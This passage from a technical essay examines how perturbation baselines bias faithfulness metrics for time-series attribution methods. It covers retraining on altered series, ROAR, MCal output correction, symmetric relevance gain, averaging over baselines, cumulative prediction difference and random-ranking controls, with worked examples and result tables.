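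Part of that score may come from the classifier responding to reconstruction error, since the rebuilt series differs slightly from the original even with every component switched on. Comparing $\tilde{x}^-$ with the full reconstruction instead of the original would remove this error. The test also evaluates components, each of which can affect many time steps, so it doesn't directly test a ranking of individual steps.

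### Training the classifier on altered series

Altered series are no longer out of distribution if the classifier has seen such series during training. Turbé and colleagues trained their networks this way. For each batch of training series, they chose a share of the time steps between 0 and 80% and a block length between 1 and 7, then overwrote that share of the steps, in blocks of that length, with draws from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. They later used the same kind of draws in the faithfulness test.

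This approach makes realism less important. White noise stands out in a smooth recording, so a network can learn to treat it as a sign that data are missing, which it can't do with a realistic fill-in.

Their main metric is the area under the curve of the relative loss of confidence, $(S(x) - S(\bar{x}))/S(x)$, where $S$ is the model's confidence and $\bar{x}$ is the series after they overwrite the top-ranked steps. Higher is better. The table shows some of the results for FordA. "Shapley sampling" estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the features.

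| Method | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | **0.380** | **0.499** | **0.650** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.364 | 0.485 | 0.438 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.207 | 0.247 | 0.272 |
| Random ranking | 0.181 | 0.214 | 0.248 |

Shapley sampling comes first with all three networks, though its lead over integrated gradients ranges from 0.014 to 0.212. KernelSHAP scores only slightly better than the random ranking, although it estimates the same Shapley values.

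A shift in distribution could still explain the loss of confidence, although Turbé and colleagues conclude that it cannot. The model was trained with noise in random places, but the test puts noise where an attribution is highest. If an attribution highlights every peak of the engine noise, the altered series has noise at every peak and nowhere else. Random placement would almost never produce that pattern, so training on noise does not prepare the model for it.

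The training also has to happen before anyone explains the model, and it can cost accuracy, as Papadeas and colleagues found.

### Is a retrained model still the same model?

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", instead alters the data after the attributions are computed. As Turbé and colleagues describe it, the evaluator removes the highest-ranked features from the training and test data, trains a new model on the altered data and measures the drop in accuracy. The new model's training data includes the replacement values, so they are no longer out of distribution.

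Turbé and colleagues object that the new model need not use the same features as the old one. Suppose a network relies entirely on step 200 of an autoregressive series, and an attribution correctly gives that step the highest score. Once that step is removed, a new network can learn to use steps 199 and 201 instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct attribution looks wrong. ROAR would then have measured how redundant the data are, a limitation that its inventors acknowledged.

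The new model may also learn from the positions of the replaced values. If an attribution highlights early steps in one class and late steps in the other, those positions are enough to predict the class. The method also requires a lot of computation, since testing five attribution methods at ten levels of removal means training 50 new models.

*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution*, the 2026 study of recommendation systems, needs only one extra model for each architecture and dataset. Model A, trained normally, supplies the attributions. Model B has the same architecture but was trained with each time step having a 5% chance of being set to zero. The test sorts the steps by model A's attributions, divides them into 20 groups, sets one group at a time to zero and records model B's output. The score is the correlation between the groups' average attributions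 and these outputs, so −1 is best.

With a convolutional network on a dataset of short-video viewing, integrated gradients scored −0.972 and a random ranking scored −0.071. On the same data, an attribution based on a transformer's raw attention weights scored +0.930, which means that removing its top-ranked steps lowered the output least.

These scores describe model A only if model B relies on the same steps. The benchmark does not report a test of this. Similar accuracy would not show it, because two networks can reach the same accuracy with different features. A simple check would be to compare the two models' attributions, or to see whether removing the same steps lowers both outputs, at least for small changes.

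Matching the 5% rate doesn't make every test input familiar either. In a sequence of 100 steps, random removal at that rate deletes a particular run of five steps about once in three million sequences, whereas an attribution that concentrates on the latest steps deletes such a run every time. The gradient-based attributions also use zero as their starting input, so they share a baseline with the test.

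How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. A researcher comparing attribution methods in general can train a model on altered series from the start, as Turbé and colleagues did, and then explain and test that same model. An engineer who has to explain a fault detector already in use cannot replace it with a different network, so results from a retrained or second model are only indirect evidence about the detector.

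### Correcting the output instead

Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and correct its output. They call the systematic push towards one class "missingness bias", and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered and on intact inputs. If a classifier predicts "fault" for 50% of intact series but only 20% of altered ones, the bias, as a KL divergence, is

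$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx 0.19.$$

Their method, MCal, applies a linear correction $R(z) = Wz + b$ to the logits $z$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the original prediction for the intact one. For a two-class model, the correction has only six parameters. Fitting took at most five seconds in their tests, and the optimisation cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

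As a simplified example of how this could help a faithfulness metric, suppose a fault detector's logit for "fault" minus its logit for "no fault" is 2 for a faulty recording and −2 for a fault-free one. A few decisive steps account for all of this difference, and replacing steps with zeros lowers it by a further 3, whichever steps are replaced. MCal could correct this by adding 3 back. The table shows the detector's confidence in the correct class.

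| Recording and steps replaced | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, irrelevant steps | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Faulty, decisive steps | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Fault-free, irrelevant steps | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Fault-free, decisive steps | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Before the correction, the gap between replacing irrelevant steps and replacing decisive ones is 0.22 for the faulty recording and 0.04 for the fault-free one. Afterwards, the gap is 0.38 for both. Missingness bias could thus produce differences between classes like those Baer and colleagues found on FordA, and a correction could remove them.

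Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, but not on time series. MCal consistently reduced the bias, often by more than retraining the model on altered inputs did. However, the comparison favored MCal, because it used a separate correction for each share of removed features, while the retrained model had to handle all shares at once. With a single correction for all shares, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

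They also report that LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans had better sufficiency after the correction. But MCal is trained to preserve the original prediction after features are removed, so sufficiency would probably improve somewhat even for a random ranking of features. The bias measure is also limited, because a model that guessed at random on altered inputs, but in the right proportions, would have a bias of 0.

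MCal stays closer than retraining does to the deployed model being explained, because it doesn't change the features that the network computes. But its correction depends only on the logits and the share of replaced steps, so it can only correct a shift in the outputs that is much the same wherever the replacement values go. It may not be able to undo a disturbance confined to certain stretches of the series, such as the one that Gaussian draws apparently caused on Wafer.

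## Can a metric be made less dependent on its baseline?

An evaluator who can't find a neutral baseline can still change how the metric turns the model's outputs into a score. Several such changes cancel the part of the baseline's effect that is the same at every time step, but not the part that varies from one time step to another.

### What subtracting two curves cancels

Suppose that overwriting any $k$ steps costs the model $D_k$ in confidence, and that overwriting a particular set $S$ of $k$ steps costs a further $L(S)$:

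$$f(x_{[S\to b]}) = f(x) - D_k - L(S).$$

Let $H_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked steps and $W_k$ the $k$ lowest-ranked ones. The gap between the least-relevant-first curve and the most-relevant-first curve is then

$$f(x_{[W_k\to b]}) - f(x_{[H_k\to b]}) = L(H_k) - L(W_k),$$

and the general damage $D_k$ has dropped out. For example, a fault detector starts at a confidence of 0.95, loses 0.3 whichever 20 steps the evaluator overwrites, and loses another 0.4 if they are the decisive ones. Its confidence falls to 0.25 in one order and 0.65 in the other. Without the general damage it would fall to 0.55 and stay at 0.95. The gap is 0.4 in both cases, whereas a deletion curve alone would make the attribution look much better with the more damaging baseline.

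The cancellation fails once confidence reaches zero. If the general damage were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the detector's confidence would end at 0 and 0.15, shrinking the gap to 0.15. A rough baseline can therefore lower a contrast score even if it harms every step equally, which may partly explain why uniform draws gave such low degradation scores on FordA.

The formula also doesn't change $L$, which depends on the baseline. This is easy to see in the four-step linear model because its output has no general damage to cancel. The table gives the average gap between the two curves, in units of the output.

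| Baseline | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | **6.5** | 3.0 |
| Series mean, 2 | 2.0 | **10.5** |

The winner changes with the baseline, just as it did for deletion alone.

Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, argued for using both ends of the ranking on time series. The usual test overwrites the high-ranked steps and looks for a steep loss of performance. They found that this can mislead, because a steep loss supports the attribution only if overwriting the low-ranked steps reduces performance less. They therefore proposed a further measure, the Perturbation Effect Size, which also accounts for the low-ranked steps.

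An average gap can hide large differences between series. An average of 0.2 may mean a gap of 0.2 for every series, or 0.4 for half of them and 0 for the rest. In *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) introduced the Consistency-Magnitude-Index, which accounts for both how consistently an attribution separates important from unimportant steps and how large the separation is. The baseline still matters with this index. They tested several replacement methods and report that the effects of the method and the size of the replaced region depend on the dataset and the model.

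### Symmetric relevance gain and its retest

Blücher and colleagues made the strongest claim for a contrast score. Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is in effect the degradation score, the average gap between the two curves, for a fully overwritten image. Their argument uses a third curve, produced by overwriting the image in random order. If the area under this curve is $R$, a perfect attribution can beat it by at most $R$ in most-relevant-first order and by at most $1-R$ in least-relevant-first order. With a damaging baseline, $R$ might be 0.1, and deletion could then separate a good attribution from a random one by only 0.1 at most. The two limits add up to 1, so the upper limit of SRG is 1 whatever the value of $R$. An attribution can't always reach that limit, and on the four-step series none could exceed 0.46.

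They tested SRG on 100 photographs in 40 settings, using every combination of five fill-in rules, four image segment counts and two networks. Deleting the most relevant segments first produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and deleting the least relevant first produced 23. SRG produced seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, the variance across settings was 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the one-sided scores but 0.0005 for SRG.

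The result did not fully hold when Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10 baselines, 12 attribution methods and 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 classifier. They found that the SRG rankings still changed with the baseline and judged them as unstable as those from insertion and deletion. They attribute the difference to the earlier baselines, none of which removed much information. The problem of confidence reaching zero would fit that explanation, since a baseline that removes information quickly leaves less space between the curves.

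The larger number of methods probably also contributed. Twelve methods form 66 pairs that can swap ranks, while the six that Blücher and colleagues used form only 15. Picard and colleagues plot the rankings but don't count the swaps or report the rankings' variance, so it is hard to say how much stability SRG lost. Their result still shows that SRG is not independent of the baseline. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024), an image study, relied on that independence when it ran SRG with a single baseline, the image's mean pixel value.

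### Averaging over several baselines

A different remedy is to run the same test with several baselines and combine the results. Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023) do this in *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification*, using four replacement rules:

- the dataset mean at each time step, which they call the "local mean"
- Gaussian draws with the mean and variance of that time step
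- the mean of the whole dataset
- Gaussian draws with the mean and variance of the whole dataset.

They also average over up to five "referee" classifiers, which they select for accuracy. For each pair of referee and replacement rule, they overwrite the highest-ranked steps in stages and calculate the area under the accuracy curve. They rescale the areas so that the best attribution method gets 0 and the worst gets 1. They then average over all pairs, rescale again and subtract from 1, so the final score, Explanation Power, is 1 for the best method in the comparison and 0 for the worst.

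On ten synthetic datasets, the ground-truth mask, scored as if it were an attribution, ranked first on nine and second on the other. On the hardest dataset, where the signal covered a tenth of a Gaussian series, the mask ranked only sixth with a single rule, such as the dataset mean at each time step, but first with all four combined. The rules were added in a fixed order, milder ones first, so the improvement may have come from the later rules themselves rather than from averaging. Ranking the mask under each rule alone would separate these explanations.

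The obvious objection is that an average over poor baselines is no better founded than one of them. For raw outputs, the objection is exactly right. Averaging the drop in output over $R$ baselines gives

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(f(x) - f(x_{[S\to b_r]})\big),$$

which is also the expected drop under a single random baseline that picks one of the $b_r$ each time. The average is therefore just another baseline, with its own favourite method. In the four-step model, averaging the drops under zero and under the series mean of 2 gives $(5, 0, -4, 0)$, the same as a constant baseline of 1. Integrated gradients from a starting input of 1 would match these drops perfectly, although nobody has argued that 1 is the right reference.

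Different baselines can also be nearly equivalent. On FordA, all four rules used by Nguyen and colleagues have a mean close to zero at every time step, so a linear model's average output would be nearly the same under each. Agreement between them would not be evidence that the shared mean is a good choice.

Explanation Power avoids the exact equivalence by rescaling the areas before averaging them, but rescaling discards the size of the differences. Areas of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 become 0, 0.5 and 1, as do areas of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A baseline that barely distinguishes the methods therefore influences the result as much as one that separates them clearly.

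Another problem is that most of the referees are not the model that produced the attribution. If that model relies on the hum of a test bench and the referees rely on the knocking of the engine, an attribution that faithfully highlights the hum will score badly. Explanation Power therefore measures how useful the highlighted steps are to accurate classifiers in general, which is closer to testing whether an attribution locates the signal in the data than to testing its faithfulness.

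Averaging over several baselines protects against choosing one for the result it gives. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly harmless changes to evaluation settings can greatly alter the outcome, and proposes ranking methods across many settings to guard against this. Evaluators who fix the set of baselines in advance can't search for the one that favours their own method. They still need to publish the score for each baseline, because a method that ranks first under every baseline can have the same mean score as one that ranks first only on average.

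Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) examined InterpretTime, a single-baseline framework by Turbé and colleagues, in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*. InterpretTime always draws replacements from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. Serramazza and colleagues noted that it assumes this one distribution is adequate, and found that it failed to rank attribution methods properly on some datasets.

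When a series has several channels, the same distribution can be a different baseline for each one. One of their datasets tracks the positions of wrists, elbows, shoulders and hips during a weightlifting exercise. They subtracted each channel's mean because the channels had very different ranges. If one centred channel varies by 50 units and another by 0.1, a draw from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ is close to the mean in the first and a large spike in the second. The metric would then favour attributions that highlight the second channel, regardless of which channels the classifier uses. Scaling each channel, or matching the draws to each channel's scale, removes this particular imbalance.

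Serramazza and colleagues instead averaged over the length of the segments that share an attribution score. They divided each channel into 5, 10, 15 and 20 equal parts and combined the four results. Grouping time steps this way reduced the running time and improved the attributions' scores. Longer segments also create fewer jumps between old and new values, but grouping doesn't reduce the influence of the replacement value.

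They also tested the attributions without a baseline, by using the best-ranked methods to select channels for a classifier. Classification became more accurate with much less data. This is useful outside evidence that the selected channels carry information about the class, but weak evidence about individual time steps. A classifier trained on fewer channels is also a different model from the one that was explained.

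### Adding up changes that would cancel

Some metrics overwrite all the steps that an attribution ranks as important at once and measure the net change in the output. Jang and colleagues point out that this lets positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose one step raises the probability of "fault" by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. Overwriting both leaves the output unchanged, so an attribution that correctly ranks them highest scores 0. An attribution that picks two minor steps, each raising the probability by 0.05, gets a higher score of 0.1.

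Their cumulative prediction difference (CPD) avoids this by adding up the absolute changes from successive replacements. For a two-class model, where each change counts once for each class, the two attributions in the example score 1.2 and 0.2. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), starts with the steps that have the smallest absolute scores:

$$\text{CPP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k^{\downarrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\downarrow})\big\rVert_1,$$

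where $x_k^{\downarrow}$ is the series after $k$ such replacements. Lower is better, because replacing unimportant steps should change little.

Integrated gradients ranks much higher under these measures. The table compares comprehensiveness, after replacing 20% of the values at once, with CPD after 50 successive replacements. Both metrics use the MIMIC-III hospital records and replace values with zeros, and higher scores are better. ExtrMask learns both a mask and the replacement values.

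| Method | Comprehensiveness | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| ExtrMask | **0.234** | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.127 | 0.013 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.006 | 0.327 |
| TIMING | 0.004 | **0.366** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.001 | 0.342 |

Integrated gradients' earlier disadvantage came partly from how evaluators sorted its scores. When Jang and colleagues replaced the top 10% of values by absolute score, 97.4% of the predictions stayed the same. Only 85.5% stayed the same when they sorted by signed score, which put the steps supporting the prediction first. This was the lowest, and therefore best, result of any method in the comparison, including ExtrMask at 93.0%.

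When tested with CPP, replacing the steps that ExtrMask and ContraLSP ranked lowest still changed the predictions considerably. Jang and colleagues explain that these methods tend to give zero importance to steps that count against the prediction. Whether this is a weakness depends on the purpose, since an engineer who only wants to know what supports a diagnosis of "fault" may not want evidence against it in the heatmap.

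The new measures still replace values with zeros or averages. After 50 replacements on MIMIC-III, integrated gradients has a CPD of 0.342 with zeros and 0.172 with averages. Cumulative scoring cannot correct for this difference because the baseline enters every term of the sum. In the four-step linear model, CPD after two replacements is the sum of $|w_i(x_i - b)|$ over the two chosen steps. Gradient times input scores higher than integrated gradients computed from a baseline of 2 when the replacement value is zero (13 to 7), but lower when it is the series mean (11 to 15).

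CPD also has no natural zero, because any order of replacement accumulates some changes. Jang and colleagues compared TIMING with 13 methods, but none was a random ranking, so we can't tell from their results how much of a score of 0.342 a random order would achieve.

### Random rankings, reversed rankings and repeated draws

A random ranking provides this missing reference and takes only a few more runs of the model. It estimates how much damage the baseline does when the steps are chosen at random. An attribution that is no better than random has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 independent random rankings.

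Nguyen and colleagues found that a random attribution beat at least one of the eight methods on 12 of 15 real datasets, and on GunPoint it beat four. Without this random control, the rankings of those methods would have looked like modest successes.

The control is fair only if it disturbs the series in a similar way. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared attributions with random masking on images and noted that isolated masked pixels lower the output beyond the effect of the information they remove. In a smooth time series, scattered replacements create more jumps than a single block does, so a random ranking of single steps may beat a good attribution that highlights a block. A better control shifts the attribution along the series by a random number of steps, wrapping the end round to the beginning, because this keeps the highlighted steps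 together.

Blücher and colleagues also use the random curve to judge the replacement rule. In settings where random replacement made the model's confidence fall quickly, the random ranking beat established attribution methods. When the most relevant features were removed first, rankings agreed best in settings where confidence fell slowly. But a slow fall is not enough to recommend a baseline, because the rule may just be restoring the removed information.

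Reversing the ranking is useful for one-sided metrics such as deletion or CPD. If the reversed order does as much damage as the original, the metric provides no evidence that the high-ranked steps matter more. For a contrast score, reversal only swaps the two curves and changes the sign, so it adds no information. The cause of a negative contrast score also cannot be identified from the score itself. On Wafer, the same feature-occlusion attributions scored below zero with Gaussian draws but well above zero with a local mean, so a bad ranking alone cannot explain the negative score.

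Random baselines also need repeated draws, and the number depends on what the evaluator wants to compare. Suppose the score for one series varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 from draw to draw. With one draw for each of 600 series, the random draws contribute a standard error of only $0.2/\sqrt{600} \approx 0.008$ to the average score. To judge a single series with a standard error of 0.01, the evaluator would need 400 draws. Using the same draws for every attribution method makes comparisons more precise, because a disruptive replacement value then affects all the methods that select that step.

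More draws reduce only this random error. Averaging over 10,000 uniform draws would measure very precisely how a network responds to uniform noise, including any tendency to classify that noise as a fault.
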